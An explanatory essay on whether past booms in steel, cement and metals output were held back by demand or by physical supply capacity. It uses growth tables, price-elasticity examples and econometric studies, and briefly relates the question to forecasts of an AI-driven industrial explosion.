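# Were historical booms in steel, cement and metals limited by demand or by supply capacity?

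## What is being asked, and how fast have steel, cement and metals grown?

Industrial economies make their buildings, machines, vehicles and power lines from steel, cement, aluminium and copper. World output of crude steel, the metal before mills roll it into products, rose from 189 million tonnes (Mt) in 1950 to 1,849 Mt in 2025, according to the World Steel Association's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026). World cement output was 62 Mt in 1926 and, according to the United States Geological Survey (USGS), 4,130 Mt in 2019. Over those periods steel grew by about 3% a year and cement by about 4.6%, but each also had booms of a decade or so in which it grew two or three times as fast.

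The peak rates in those booms may have been close to a physical limit, with the mills, mines and kilns, and the firms that build them, working about as fast as they could. Or they may only reflect how many flats, ships and cars people were willing to pay for at the time, and how many new plants investors thought they could keep busy. In that case, industry might have gone a good deal faster with more orders.

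The evidence for a supply ceiling is that world steel output grew no faster than 7.4% a year in any of the five-year periods since 1950 that the World Steel Association reports, even though booms came in different countries, under different governments and with different technology. The evidence for demand is historical. Martin Lynch's *The past and future of global minerals demand*, published by the Australasian Institute of Mining and Metallurgy (AusIMM), counts five long cycles since 1900 and names the pace of urban and suburban building as their main driver. Lynch makes an exception for copper, calling demand from 2000 to 2020 "almost certainly supply-constrained" and putting growth in true demand at 4.5% a year or more. He shows no calculation for that figure, but recorded growth was slower. Mine output rose from 12.6 Mt in 1999 (USGS, *U.S. Statistics for copper*) to 20.6 Mt in 2020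 (Flanagan 2024, *Copper*), or about 2.4% a year. Demand may therefore have limited steel while mine supply limited copper in the same boom.

The answer matters because some writers on artificial intelligence expect an industrial explosion, in which automated factories and robots build more of themselves and physical output grows ever faster, perhaps doubling every year or so. Five annual doublings would take world steel output from 1,849 Mt to about 59,000 Mt. At the fastest pace steel has sustained for a generation, the same increase would take more than fifty years. If past peaks were physical ceilings, automation would have to overcome a limit that held through two world wars and China's building boom. The historical record is much weaker evidence against the forecast if demand and investment set the peaks.

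### What can hold output down

Throughput is how many tonnes of a material an industry produces or processes in a year. Capacity is the most its existing plants or mines could produce in a year, and capacity utilisation is actual output as a share of capacity. Tuck (2020) reports in *Iron and Steel* that American steelmakers produced 81.6 Mt in 2017 and used 74% of their capacity. Their capacity was therefore about 110 Mt, so in theory they could have produced a third more without building new plants.

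Whether it would have paid to do so is a separate matter, and three terms cover the possibilities:

- Output is **demand-limited** when it grew no faster because buyers would not have taken more at a price that covered its cost, though producers could have supplied it.
- It is **supply-limited** when producers could not deliver more in the time, though buyers wanted more at a price above cost.
- It is **investment-limited** when firms could have built capacity sooner but chose not to, because they doubted that demand would last.

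The investment-limited case is hard to classify. While it lasts, it looks exactly like a supply limit: plants run full, prices are high and customers wait. But the shortage results from a decision made years earlier, because every plant and mine has a lead time, the interval from the decision to build it to its first output. A steelmaker who declined to order a furnace in 2001 has nothing extra to sell in 2004, however high the price goes. For the question of physical ceilings, this case belongs with demand, because the furnace could have been built.

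Output in any year is the smaller of what buyers would take and what producers could deliver, and production figures contain only that smaller amount. The fastest recorded growth is therefore a minimum estimate of how fast producers at the time could expand. We can treat it as the maximum only with separate evidence that they could not have expanded faster.

Supply can also fall short in three different ways, which operate on different timescales.

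Over a period of months, existing capacity limits output. Output can be well below that limit, even in a hard-pressed industry. According to USGS figures, about 49% of American primary aluminium smelting capacity was idle at the end of 2020 (0.88 Mt of 1.79 Mt a year). Restarting a smelter takes crews, repairs and a great deal of electricity, so nominal capacity overstates what a country could use next month, but a restart is still far quicker than building a new plant.

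Over several years, the speed at which builders can add capacity limits growth. That speed depends on how long a single project takes and on how many projects the supply of engineers, cranes, equipment and power allows at once. An industry already running at full capacity could still double its output in three years if builders could put up enough plants at the same time. An industrial explosion would have to raise this limit, and most of the argument over the historical record is about where it lies.

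The amount of a mineral in the ground limits output over decades, and sooner if output grows fast. Geologists distinguish resources, the material located with reasonable confidence, from reserves, the part that miners could extract at a profit today. Jaskula (2026), in *Lithium*, gives world lithium reserves of 37 Mt and measured and indicated resources of about 150 Mt, against mine output of 290,000 tonnes in 2025. At constant output, the reserves would last about 128 years. If output kept growing at 24.5% a year, its average since 2015, miners would exhaust the reserves in about 15 years and the resources, which are about four times as large, in about 21. Both quantities grow as companies explore, and Jaskula notes that lithium resources have risen substantially. Geological limits therefore affect how long fast growth can last much more than whether it can start.

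### From a growth rate to a doubling time

The average annual growth rate *g* between two years that lie *n* years apart is

*g* = (output at end ÷ output at start)^(1/*n*) − 1

and the doubling time, the years that output takes to double at that steady rate, is

*T* = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693.

World steel output, for example, rose from 112 Mt in 1946 to 704 Mt in 1974, a factor of 6.29 in 28 years. The 28th root of 6.29 is 1.068, so output grew by an average of 6.8% a year. At that rate it doubles in about 10.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.068).

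Statisticians disagree about output in the chaotic year from which that example starts. A series that puts 1946 at 123 Mt and 1974 at 708 Mt gives growth of 6.5% a year and a doubling time of 11.1 years. Growth was also uneven. The World Steel Association's figures show average annual growth of 7.4% in 1950–55, between 5.1% and 5.6% in each five-year period from 1955 to 1970, and 1.6% in 1970–75.

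Dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate gives a reasonably accurate doubling time at 5% or 10%. At 100% it gives 0.7 years instead of the correct one year, so the table below uses the full formula throughout.

### The fastest growth on record

The table shows the fastest decades for the main materials, along with some more ordinary booms, several national cases and two battery metals. The world steel figures from 1950 on come from the World Steel Association. The copper figures come from USGS, which counted smelter output until 1970. The Japanese and Chinese tonnages are approximate, so their growth rates could be off by about half a percentage point.

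Three letters mark the rows that need care. **B**, for small base, means the row starts below 250,000 tonnes a year, which is an arbitrary cutoff. **R**, for recovery, means it starts below a level the industry had already reached before a slump or before the end of a war. **W**, for window, means it covers less than five years.

| Material and place | Years | Output at start (Mt) | Output at end (Mt) | Growth a year | Doubling time (years) | Mark |
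|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, world | 1946–74 | 112 | 704 | 6.8% | 10.6 | R |
| Steel, world | 1945–55 | 101 | 269 | 10.3% | 7.1 | R |
| Steel, world | 1950–60 | 189 | 347 | 6.3% | 11.4 | |
| Steel, world | 2000–10 | 850 | 1,435 | 5.4% | 13.2 | |
| Steel, Japan | 1960–70 | about 22 | about 93 | 15.5% | 4.8 | |
| Steel, China | 2000–10 | about 130 | about 640 | 17.3% | 4.3 | |
| Cement, world | 1945–55 | 49.5 | 217 | 15.9% | 4.7 | R |
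| Cement, world | 1950–60 | 133 | 317 | 9.1% | 8.0 | |
| Cement, world | 2001–11 | 1,750 | 3,590 | 7.4% | 9.6 | |
| Cement, China | 2000–11 | about 600 | about 2,000 | 11.6% | 6.3 | |
| Aluminium, world | 1933–43 | 0.142 | 1.95 | 29.9% | 2.6 | B, R |
| Aluminium, world | 1950–60 | 1.49 | 4.49 | 11.7% | 6.3 | R |
| Copper, world | 1895–1905 | 0.335 | 0.712 | 7.8% | 9.2 | |
| Copper, world | 1932–42 | 1.03 | 2.71 | 10.2% | 7.1 | R |
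| Copper, world | 1950–60 | 2.51 | 4.21 | 5.3% | 13.4 | R |
| Aluminium, United States | 1939–43 | 0.149 | 0.835 | 53.8% | 1.6 | B, W |
| Magnesium, United States | 1939–43 | 0.003 | 0.167 | 172% | 0.7 | B, W |
| Lithium, world | 2015–25 | 0.033 | 0.290 | 24.5% | 3.2 | B |
| Lithium, world | 2024–25 | 0.222 | 0.290 | 31% | 2.6 | B, W |
| Nickel, world | 2024–25 | 3.71 | 3.90 | 5.1% | 13.9 | W |
| Nickel, Indonesia | 2024–25 | 2.31 | 2.60 | 12.6% | 5.9 | W |

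The 2015 lithium figure comes from the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Commodity Profile Lithium* (2026). It lists the second-largest producing country at 11,700 tonnes, or 36% of the world total, which implies a total of about 32,500 tonnes. Jaskula's totals for 2024 and 2025 leave out the small US output. The nickel figures are from Stewart's *Nickel* (2026).

Worldwide, the unmarked rows show growth of 5.4% to 9.1% a year, which means doubling in eight to thirteen years. Individual countries grew faster, with steel doubling in under five years in Japan and China. The fastest rates, up to a doubling every eight months, are all in rows marked with at least one letter.

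### Why some of the rates run high

Growth from a small base tends to be high in percentage terms for both arithmetic and economic reasons. American magnesium, which the government wanted for aircraft and incendiary bombs, illustrates the arithmetic. Annual output rose about 55-fold between 1939 and 1943, an increase of 164,000 tonnes. American raw steel output grew only 2.6% a year between 1941 and 1944, from 75.2 Mt to 81.3 Mt, but that increase of 6.1 Mt was about 37 times as large.

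The economic side matters more for the question of ceilings. A small industry can draw labor, equipment and power from the large economy around it. Four thousand extra electricians, a few dozen rectifiers and a power station are a lot for a magnesium producer but very little for the United States, so the producer can multiply its size before it strains the supply of anything. Steel cannot draw on the rest of the economy in this way, because it already takes a large share of the heavy construction, ore, coal and transport, and new steelworks are themselves made of steel. The constraint is even tighter when everything in an economy grows at once.

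A material's percentage growth also tends to be high at first and then taper off, as Moore (1944) warned in *The Rise in Total Output of Industrial Materials*, which compared American production of 47 commodities in the two world wars. To test how much this mattered, Moore dropped the eight commodities that had grown fastest between the wars, including aluminium, magnesium and petroleum. Without them, materials output rose 27% from 1914 to 1917, instead of 32%.

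World aluminium after 1950 is a clear example of the tapering. Its growth slowed from 11.7% a year in the 1950s to 8.0% in the 1960s and 4.8% in the 1970s. But annual output rose by 3.0 Mt in the 1950s, 5.2 Mt in the 1960s and 5.7 Mt in the 1970s. The falling percentages therefore don't show that the industry was losing its ability to expand, because it built and filled more capacity in each decade than in the one before.

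Recovery from a slump or a war is the most common distortion in the table. After output collapses, the plants remain, so producers can raise output mostly by calling back workers and relighting furnaces. World output of pig iron, the iron that blast furnaces make from ore and that steelworks refine, fell from 98.5 Mt in 1929 to 39.8 Mt in 1932. It then grew by 21% a year, a rate that doubles output in 3.6 years, and reached 104 Mt in 1937, about 6% above its 1929 level. The 21% is therefore nearly worthless as a measure of how quickly the world could build ironworks.

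In Moore's index, American output of industrial materials grew by 12% a year from 1932 to 1937, in the middle of the Depression decade. That was faster than in the first three years of the First World War (slightly less than 10% a year) or the Second (slightly more than 10%). Moore also estimated how much slack a slump leaves. Output fell by 18% between 1937 and 1938, but the plant that had made the 1937 output was presumably still there, so production could rise by at least 23% before anyone needed a new factory. By the same method, the slack was 7% in 1914 and 3% in 1939. These estimates are minimums because they treat the previous peak as full capacity and so miss what Moore called the "invisible supply" of unused resources.

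The measured growth rate can therefore depend heavily on the starting year. Moore's index rose by an average of 12.6% a year from the trough of 1938 to 1942, but by 10.5% from 1939 and 5.6% from the peak of 1937. The last figure comes closest to the growth of American industry's capacity, because 1937 and 1942 were both busy years.

World steel needs the same correction, which lowers the headline growth rate considerably. Output reached 172 Mt in 1943, then fell to 101 Mt in 1945 as the German and Japanese industries collapsed. Growth was 10.3% a year from 1945 to 1955, but 3.8% from 1943 to 1955. Even over the long run to 1974, starting from 1943 instead of 1946 lowers growth from 6.8% to 4.7% a year and lengthens the doubling time from 10.6 to about 15 years. However, some of the works that produced the 1943 tonnage no longer existed in 1946 and had to be rebuilt, so the true rate at which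 the world added steelmaking capacity after the war lies somewhere between the two figures. The unmarked rate for 1950–60, 6.3%, is probably the better guide to growth in that boom, because output in 1950 had already passed the 1943 level.

A short window misleads when it catches a spurt and leaves out what came before or after. Lithium is an example that involves no war or slump. Output rose by 31% in 2025 and by 24.5% a year over ten years. USGS puts production outside the United States at 6,100 tonnes in 1994, and growth from then to 2025 averaged about 13% a year. American magnesium is the extreme case. Output grew by 172% a year for four years, then fell from 167,000 tonnes in 1943 to 4,820 tonnes in 1946 after the government stopped buying. Growth from 1939 to 1946 averaged 6.8% a year, which happens to match world steel's rate in its long boom.

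Small changes in how the endpoints are averaged can also affect measured growth. Using three-month averages around the starting and finishing dates, Moore found that monthly output rose 33% over the first 45 months of the first war and 27% over the same span of the second. With two-month averages at the start, the rises were 32% and 33%.

None of this makes the marked rates false. Americans produced 167,000 tonnes of magnesium in 1943, mostly in plants that had not existed four years earlier, which is good evidence of how fast a small industry can grow when a rich country backs it. But applying that rate to all of steel or cement requires an argument about where the builders, power and ore would come from.

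National growth rates need a similar caveat, though no letter marks them, because a country can import what it cannot yet make or mine. According to the World Steel Association, Japan mined almost no iron ore in 2024 and imported 96 Mt, while China imported 1,238 Mt and produced about 300 Mt, adjusted to a comparable iron content. Growing countries also bought foreign machinery and designs. The world as a whole cannot import, which is one reason its total has never grown as fast as Japan's or China's. The other is that the world total averages fast-growing countries with slow-growing ones. Between 2000 and 2010 world steel output rose by 585 Mt, of which China accounted for roughly 510 Mt.

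National booms also end, and a growth rate measured across the boom doesn't show this. EARTH Magazine's *Mineral Resource of the Month* put Chinese cement output at about 2 billion tonnes in 2011. Ritchie's *China uses as much cement in two years as the US did* gives 2.4 billion for 2020. Growth between those years averaged about 2% a year, down from almost 12%.

The two battery metals are the only rows with recent information on the state of the market, and producers of both were growing more slowly than they could have. Lithium miners raised output by 31% in 2025, but Jaskula reports that some of them cut production or postponed expansion that year because prices were low. World consumption was 263,000 tonnes, less than the 290,000 tonnes mined. Firms had decided on much of the new capacity between 2021 and early 2023, when prices were high.

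Nickel is an even clearer case. Stewart cites estimates from the International Nickel Study Group, an intergovernmental body, that production has exceeded consumption every year since 2022, including by 182,000 tonnes in 2024. Indonesia nonetheless added about 290,000 tonnes in 2025. Australian output fell by more than half as companies mothballed unprofitable mines, and several mines in the Philippines cut back, so world production rose by only about 190,000 tonnes. The 5.1% growth in the table is net of these cuts.

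## How can a demand limit be told from a supply limit?

Economists model each year's output as the point where two curves cross. The demand curve gives the amount buyers would take at each price, and the supply curve gives the amount producers would deliver. To tell which side limited output, we need to know how much more buyers would have taken at a lower price and how much more producers could have delivered at a higher one. Output data can't be used to work out either amount, because they give only the crossing point. Economists call this the identification problem.

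### The same 10% at two different prices

Suppose a country's mills sell 100 Mt of steel in one year at $500 a tonne, which just covers their costs. The next year they sell 110 Mt, and their costs stay the same.

Output is 110 Mt in both cases, but the price differs. If the price is still $500, the cost of making a tonne, everyone who wanted steel at that price got it. The mills had spare capacity or had built enough in time, and output was demand-limited. If the price has risen to $1,000, twice the cost, some buyers who would have paid $600 or $800 went without. Output was then supply-limited or, if the mills had earlier passed up the chance to expand, investment-limited.

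We can estimate how much demand went unmet from the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount buyers take when the price changes by 1%. If output rises by a factor *q* while the price rises by a factor *p*, buyers would have taken more at the old price by a factor

*d* = *q* × *p*^*η*

where *η* is the size of the elasticity without its minus sign. Stuermer (2017), in *Industrialization and the Demand for Mineral Commodities*, used data for 15 countries, some of them going back to 1840, and put the long-run figure at about 0.7 for aluminium, 0.4 for copper and 0.2 or less for tin and zinc. With 0.4, *d* is 1.1 × 2^0.4, or 1.45. Buyers would have taken 145 Mt at $500, so the doubled price turned away about 35 Mt of demand. With 0.2 the total is 126 Mt, and with 0.7 it is 179 Mt.

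Copper and aluminium came close to these two cases. They traded at similar prices in 2001, according to the World Bank's *Drivers of metal prices since 1900*. Over the next two decades the real price of copper rose nearly fourfold. The real price of aluminium changed little because China kept building more capacity than its own economy needed.

The formula also gives a rough check on Lynch's estimate that true copper demand grew by 4.5% a year or more from 2000 to 2020. Mine output rose 1.63-fold between 1999 and 2020. If the real price tripled, demand at the old price rose 2.5-fold, or 4.5% a year. If the price quadrupled, demand at the old price rose 5.1% a year. These figures are probably too high, because some of the price rise covered higher mining costs, and demand lost to higher costs shouldn't count as demand that miners failed to meet.

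The gap between price and cost matters more than the change in price, because a price can stay flat while supply is short. If steel had sold for $1,000 in both years and cost $500 to make, the mills would have been supply-limited throughout.

### Reading the signs

**Price against cost.** Costs differ from plant to plant, and the price has to cover the costs of the highest-cost plant whose output buyers need. If most mines spend $40 a tonne and the last ones needed spend $90, a price of $95 gives most owners a large profit without any shortage, so comparing the price with average cost would wrongly suggest a shortage. For growth over several years, it is best to compare the price with the full cost of a new plant, including a normal return to its investors.

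Prices can also rise for reasons unrelated to how fast anyone can build. The newspaper The National (2026) reported that the price of aluminium rose by a third between January 2025 and April 2026, a period in which the Iran war disrupted shipping in the Middle East. Cartels also raise prices. *150 Years of Boom and Bust* (Stuermer, 2014) describes how copper and tin producers repeatedly restricted output and held stocks to push prices up. A cartel leaves some of its capacity idle while its price is far above cost, so low utilisation during a period of high prices helps to identify one.

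If mill capacity limits steel output, utilisation must be high, because a mill with idle furnaces and enough ore could make more steel. But high utilisation doesn't prove that capacity is the limit. Stuermer, citing the economist Marian Radetzki, notes that mining firms commonly keep utilisation high after demand and prices have fallen. A mine's owners have already paid for the shafts and machines, and they earn something on every tonne that sells for more than its running cost.

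Low utilisation can also occur when supply is the limit. Even when metal is scarce, furnaces stand idle if their operators cannot get ore, coke or electricity, and the constraint is then the supply of those inputs. Capacity statistics may also include old plants that would lose money at any likely price, which lowers measured utilisation.

A mill that makes 1 Mt a month and has orders for 6 Mt has a six-month order queue. Queues are most useful where prices are slow to move, because excess demand then lengthens queues instead of raising prices. But duplicate orders inflate queues. A shipyard that needs 10,000 tonnes and fears a shortage may order that amount from each of three mills, tripling its apparent demand, then cancel two of the orders when the first delivery arrives.

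Order books at the firms that build furnaces, kilns and mining trucks are more informative. If they are full for years ahead, steelmakers cannot expand faster even if they want to. If they are short while steel is scarce, steelmakers have chosen not to expand, and the boom is limited by investment.

**Stocks.** When stocks fall, consumers are using more than producers make. But buyers who expect a shortage also hoard, which raises prices and can cause the shortage they feared. After the Korean War began in 1950, governments and firms that remembered the shortages of the Second World War built up stocks of industrial materials. Prices jumped, then fell back within about two years as those governments and firms sold.

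Stock changes can also distort consumption figures. For the years up to 1918, Stuermer had to calculate each country's metal use as production plus imports minus exports. This method counts metal added to warehouse stocks as metal used.

Profit margins reflect both price and cost, and comparing them along a chain of production can show which stage is short of capacity. If steelmakers have low margins while mining companies have high ones, steel buyers are paying for a shortage of ore. This is the pattern to look for in the ore boom of the 2000s.

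The level of a margin is harder to interpret. An old plant that is already written off can report good profits at a price too low to pay for a new one. State-owned firms with cheap credit may keep building while they earn almost nothing, so thin margins do not always mean that expansion has stopped.

**Idle capacity afterwards.** If a third of an industry's plants stand idle five years after a boom, firms could evidently add capacity faster than lasting demand required. But firms order plants when prices are high and finish them years later, so the same industry can be short of capacity at the start of a boom and have far too much at the end, as with the lithium mines that opened into a weak market in 2025. We therefore need to know when firms ordered the idle plants as well as how many there are. Some plants also close for reasons that have little to do with the boom, such as a cheaper competitor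 appearing elsewhere.

### When prices cannot move

Prices and margins are reliable evidence of a supply limit or a demand limit only if sellers raise prices when supply is short. For much of the twentieth century, sellers often were not free to do this or chose not to.

A flat iron ore price in the 1960s is weak evidence that ore was plentiful, because mining companies and steelmakers negotiated the price and, before 2005, changed it at most once a year, even during inflation. According to the World Bank, negotiated pricing ended in 2010.

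The choice of price series can affect how much of a price movement is attributed to demand or to supply. Stuermer's main results use London prices, which the market set. When he used New York prices instead, supply disruptions explained considerably more of the movement in copper and tin prices, and world demand explained less. He attributes the difference to American stockpiling, trade restrictions and prices set by producers.

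Wartime governments fixed prices, so unmet demand led to rationing, queues and black markets, as it did under central planning in peacetime. When a government lifts controls, the price can jump, which is easy to mistake for a new shortage. Stuermer suggests that part of the 1973 rise in oil prices was a catch-up of this sort, after years of rising prices for other commodities.

### How price studies separate demand from supply

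Where markets set prices, economists can analyze several indicators together. Their main tool is the structural vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from the recent past of all of them. Stuermer's version uses three annual series: the growth of world GDP, the growth of world output of a metal, and the logarithm of the metal's real price. It works in four steps.

1. **Predict.** The economist estimates how each series depends on the previous few years of all three, with a trend to absorb slow changes such as falling costs. The part of each year's figures that the equations fail to predict is a surprise.
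2. **Make assumptions about causes.** A surprise rise in the price could come from a building boom, a strike or a government stockpile. Three series need three assumptions to separate these causes, and Stuermer bases his on which effects last.
3. **Solve for the shocks.** The assumptions leave only one way to divide each year's surprises among the three causes.
4. **Replay history.** The economist feeds one type of shock through the equations and leaves out the other two. The result is the path the price would have taken if only that type had occurred.

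The three assumptions are the three zeros in this table.

| Type of shock | Example | Lasting effect on world GDP | Lasting effect on the metal's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate demand | China industrialises faster than expected | possible | possible |
| Supply | A strike or a cartel cuts output | zero | possible |
| Other demand | A government builds a stockpile | zero | zero |

The reasoning behind the bottom row is that stockpiling temporarily raises output at existing mines but does not lead companies to open new ones.

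### What the studies found

Stuermer applied the method to copper, lead, tin and zinc from 1840 to 2010. He found that demand shocks drove most of the large price swings, including the booms of the 1850s, the decades after the Second World War and 2003–07. These shocks affected prices for five to fifteen years, depending on the metal. Supply shocks mattered only for copper and tin, where a few producers dominated the market, and he generally puts their effect at five years or less. The published version, *150 Years of Boom and Bust* (2016), extends the data to 2014 and reaches the same conclusions.

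Jacks and Stuermer (2018), in *What Drives Commodity Price Booms and Busts?*, extended the test to 15 commodities, including steel, from 1870 to 2015. On average, aggregate demand shocks explained 31% of price movements, supply shocks 20% and other demand shocks 49%. Capliez, Grekou and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Mineral Commodity Prices?*, covered up to 65 minerals since 1900, among them steel, pig iron and cement. They started from a range of plausible values for each relationship, based partly on earlier estimates, and updated it with the data, rather than assuming that some effects were exactly zero. The table gives the share of price movements explained by each type of shock.

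| Study | Period | Aggregate demand | Supply | Other demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacks and Stuermer, five metals | 1871–1914 | 28% | 23% | 49% |
| | 1919–39 | 26% | 31% | 43% |
| | 1949–2015 | 34% | 20% | 46% |
| Capliez and colleagues, up to 65 minerals | 1900–13 | 17% | 21% | 62% |
| | 1948–70 | 26% | 21% | 53% |
| | 1998–2020 | 27% | 16% | 57% |

The two studies measure these shares somewhat differently, but in both, supply shocks account for a third or less in every period. The split between the two kinds of demand is less certain. *Demand Shocks Fuel Commodity Price Booms and Busts* (Stuermer, 2017) summarises an earlier version of the Jacks and Stuermer work, which left out steel. In that version, aggregate demand's share for metals after 1949 was 42%, compared with 34% in the later version. Miller and Martínez (2026) found that aggregate demand was the main driver of copper prices,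 whereas Capliez and colleagues attributed 65% of copper's price movements since 1998 to demand specific to copper.

The "other demand" category is also a residual, containing whatever the first two categories do not explain. Jacks and Stuermer count changes in buyers' expectations of future supply as part of it. If manufacturers hoard copper because they expect mines to produce too little, the method counts the hoarding as a demand shock, even though a concern about supply caused it. *Quantifying Demand Shocks in the Green and Digital Transition* (2026) tries to measure demand directly by adding an index derived from the industries that use cobalt, copper and nickel.

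The assumption about world GDP is a bigger problem for judging physical limits. In the models with strict zeros, only an aggregate demand shock can change GDP permanently, so if a shortage of steel had held back world growth for good, the method would have counted it as weak demand. Stuermer admits that the assumption seems strong, but points out that even unexpected cuts in oil supply had a significant effect on American GDP for only two years, and the metals he studied matter less than oil. That is reasonable for zinc but less so for steel, which goes into nearly every building and machine. Even disruptions to copper supply depress industrial activity in importing countries, at least temporarily, according to Bastianin, Rossini and Testa's *Industrial Metal Supply Shocks and Heterogeneous Macroeconomic Effects*. A shortage of one metal can therefore reduce demand for others, whose output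 then appears to be limited by demand.

The studies have two gaps that matter for the booms in steel and cement. Stuermer's study and the joint study by Jacks and Stuermer both adjust separately for each year of the world wars and their aftermath (1914–21 and 1939–48 in the joint study) because governments were controlling markets, so we can learn almost nothing from them about wartime mobilisation. Capliez and colleagues cover cement but use American prices to stand in for world ones. This works for copper, which is shipped worldwide, but cement is so cheap and heavy that producers sell most of it near the kiln. American cement prices are therefore little guide to whether kilns in China were keeping up with demand.

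### What starts a boom and what paces it

A finding that demand shocks caused the price booms does not show that demand limited output. The studies examine what made the price move away from its expected path. To find out what limited output, we need to know how far producers could respond once the price had moved.

In the example of the mills whose price doubled, no mill closed and no one went on strike. Only demand changed, so a perfect structural study would correctly attribute the whole price rise to a demand shock. Yet supply limited the growth in output, which rose by only 10% when buyers would have taken 45% more at the old price.

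How much of an increase in demand turns into output depends on the price elasticity of supply, the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by 1%. With a supply elasticity *φ* and the same *η* as before, a demand increase by a factor *d* raises the price by a factor of *d*^(1/(*φ* + *η*)) and output by a factor of *d*^(*φ*/(*φ* + *η*)). The table shows the results for the same 45% increase in demand, with *η* at 0.4.

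| Supply elasticity | Price, relative to before | Output, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no response) | 2.54 | 1.00 |
| 0.14 (the doubled-price example) | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.58 | 1.46 | 1.25 |
| 0.94 | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| No limit (any amount at cost) | 1.00 | 1.45 |

A structural study would attribute 100% of any price change to demand in every row, although output growth ranges from zero to 45%.

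The values 0, 0.58 and 0.94 are close to real estimates for copper. *The Power of Prices* (Bogmans, Pescatori and colleagues, 2024) estimates how producers respond to price changes they did not cause, using booms and slumps specific to large individual countries. If one big consumer suddenly buys more copper, the world price rises for miners everywhere, and the miners' response traces out the supply curve. In data for 1960–2021, a price rise had no effect on copper output in the same year, but a 10% rise increased output by about 6% a year later and about 9% after five years.

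If demand shifted once and stayed at its new level, the first, third and fourth rows would describe the same boom at its start, after one year and after five years. The price would jump, then fall back as mines increased output. However, the estimates are imprecise, and they average across countries without weighting by size, so a small producer counts as much as Chile. For zinc, the five-year response was only about 3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Capliez and colleagues also found weak short-run responses across the minerals they studied, and these responses weakened over the century.

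Stuermer's long-run study found that after an unexpected rise in world demand, copper output stayed significantly higher for about three years, but the price stayed up for as long as fifteen. Slow supply is probably not the only reason, because buyers also adjust slowly. His separate study of industrialisation found that metal consumption closes only 8–15% of the gap to its long-run level each year.

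The World Bank's summary of the past 120 years attributes the long price cycles to both spurts of industrialisation and "a sluggish supply response".

Even a high price that lasts for years does not prove a physical limit. Stuermer, writing for the Dallas Fed, describes shocks as changes that firms did not anticipate, with prices moving as firms discover that they have invested too little or too much. The studies therefore measure how long recovery from a surprise takes, and they cannot show whether supply or investment limited a boom. Telling the two apart requires evidence about investment decisions and about the firms that build plants.

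### A checklist for the case studies

1. **Could prices move?** If a government, cartel or long-term contract held them in place, use rationing, black-market prices and queues instead.
2. **Was the price well above the full cost of a new plant?** If prices were free and it was not, output was demand-limited.
3. **Were the plants full?** If not, find out whether they lacked orders, ore or power, or whether a cartel kept them idle.
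4. **Were buyers using the material or hoarding it?** Stocks and cancelled orders help to separate the two.
5. **Which stage earned the unusual profits?** That stage is the likeliest bottleneck.
6. **Did high prices outlast the lead time of a new plant or mine?** A shorter spike may only mean that the boom surprised investors.
7. **Could the builders of plants have taken more orders?** If they could, a shortage of capacity was investment-limited.
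8. **How much capacity stood idle afterwards, and when did firms order it?** Idle plants are evidence that industry could build quickly, but plants ordered late in the boom say little about its early years.

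## What set the pace of demand and investment in peacetime?

A steel beam can stay in its building for fifty years or more, and the building needs no more steel in the meantime. All the steel now in buildings, machines and infrastructure is called the in-use stock. Each year, buyers order only enough steel to enlarge this stock and replace what they scrap. Demand for cement and copper works the same way.

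### Demand follows the growth of the stock

In symbols,

yearly demand = (stock growth rate + scrapping rate) × stock

Suppose a country has 1,000 Mt of steel in use and scraps 2% of it a year. If the stock grows by 10% a year, buyers need 120 Mt: 100 Mt for additions and 20 Mt for replacement. If growth slows to 5%, they need 70 Mt, so mills lose 42% of their orders even though the stock is still growing. If the stock stops growing, orders fall to 20 Mt, a sixth of the boom level.

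The actual fall in orders is often steeper, because little of a young stock is old enough to scrap. If everything lasted exactly fifty years, a stock that had always grown by 10% a year would lose less than 0.1% a year to scrapping. The same slowdown to 5% would at first cut orders by about half.

American data from between the wars show how sharply steel orders can swing. Boschan (1954), in *Productive Capacity, Industrial Production, and Steel Requirements*, compared steel output with an index of all industrial production. In 1929 mills made about 520,000 tonnes of steel for each point of the index. By 1932 total production had collapsed, and mills made only about 260,000 tonnes per point. Boschan gives two reasons for the fall in steel per point. The share of industrial production from makers of machinery and vehicles, who use a lot of steel, fell from 20% to 12%. Firms also ran down their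 working stocks of steel.

Boschan then separated lasting growth from the business cycle. A one-point change in the index during a cycle went with a change of about 0.78 Mt in steel output, while a point of lasting growth went with 0.35 Mt. A steelmaker who used a cyclical upswing to forecast demand would have built more than twice the capacity that lasting growth required.

### Where the stock levels off

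A country's stock also tends to stop growing fast once its people have most of the buildings, roads and machines they want. Pauliuk, Wang and Müller (2013), in *Steel All over the World*, estimated the steel stock in about 200 countries. They found 11 to 16 tonnes per person in countries with a long industrial history, such as the United States, Britain and Germany, where growth had slowed or stopped. In South Korea and Portugal, which industrialised later, they found 6 to 10 tonnes and rapid growth. They estimated that stocks stop growing at about 13 tonnes per person, give or take 2, with some 10 tonnes of that in construction.

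If a country keeps a constant stock of 13 tonnes of steel per person and scraps 2% of it each year, it needs 260 kg of new steel per person a year. A country with half that stock and the same scrapping rate needs 585 kg if its stock is growing by 7% a year. Steel use per person can therefore more than halve when a country finishes building, even if nobody has become poorer and mills have had no trouble supplying the metal.

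The evidence for cement is weaker. *Elaborating the History of Our Cementing Societies* (Cao and colleagues, 2017) estimated cement stocks of 10 to 40 tonnes per person in the main industrialised and transition countries. Stocks per person generally followed an S-shaped curve, which flattens at the top, but they had risen over the past century in nearly every country. The range is too wide for a cement producer to predict from it when demand will level off.

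There are also reasons to doubt that steel has a fixed saturation level. Researchers estimate the stock of steel in use by adding up decades of deliveries and subtracting what they assume people have scrapped, so the estimate depends partly on how long they assume buildings and machines last. *Patterns of Iron Use in Societal Evolution* (Müller, Wang and Duval, 2011) puts the plateau at 8 to 12 tonnes of iron per person in the United States, France and Britain, but finds no plateau yet in Japan, Canada or Australia. The levels also reflect each country's incomes, prices and technologies, and people might want more if steel products became much cheaper.

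*Consumption of industrial commodities per capita and income per capita*, a World Bank comparison, shows that as incomes rose, China's use of copper and coal per person followed much the same path as in earlier industrialisers, but its use of iron ore grew at a pace and scale without precedent. This is partly because the World Bank counted China's ore by gross weight, and much Chinese ore contains little iron. A country with a young steel stock also has little scrap to melt and must make more of its steel from ore. Even so, the path of earlier industrialisers was a poor guide to how much steel the next one would want, and how quickly.

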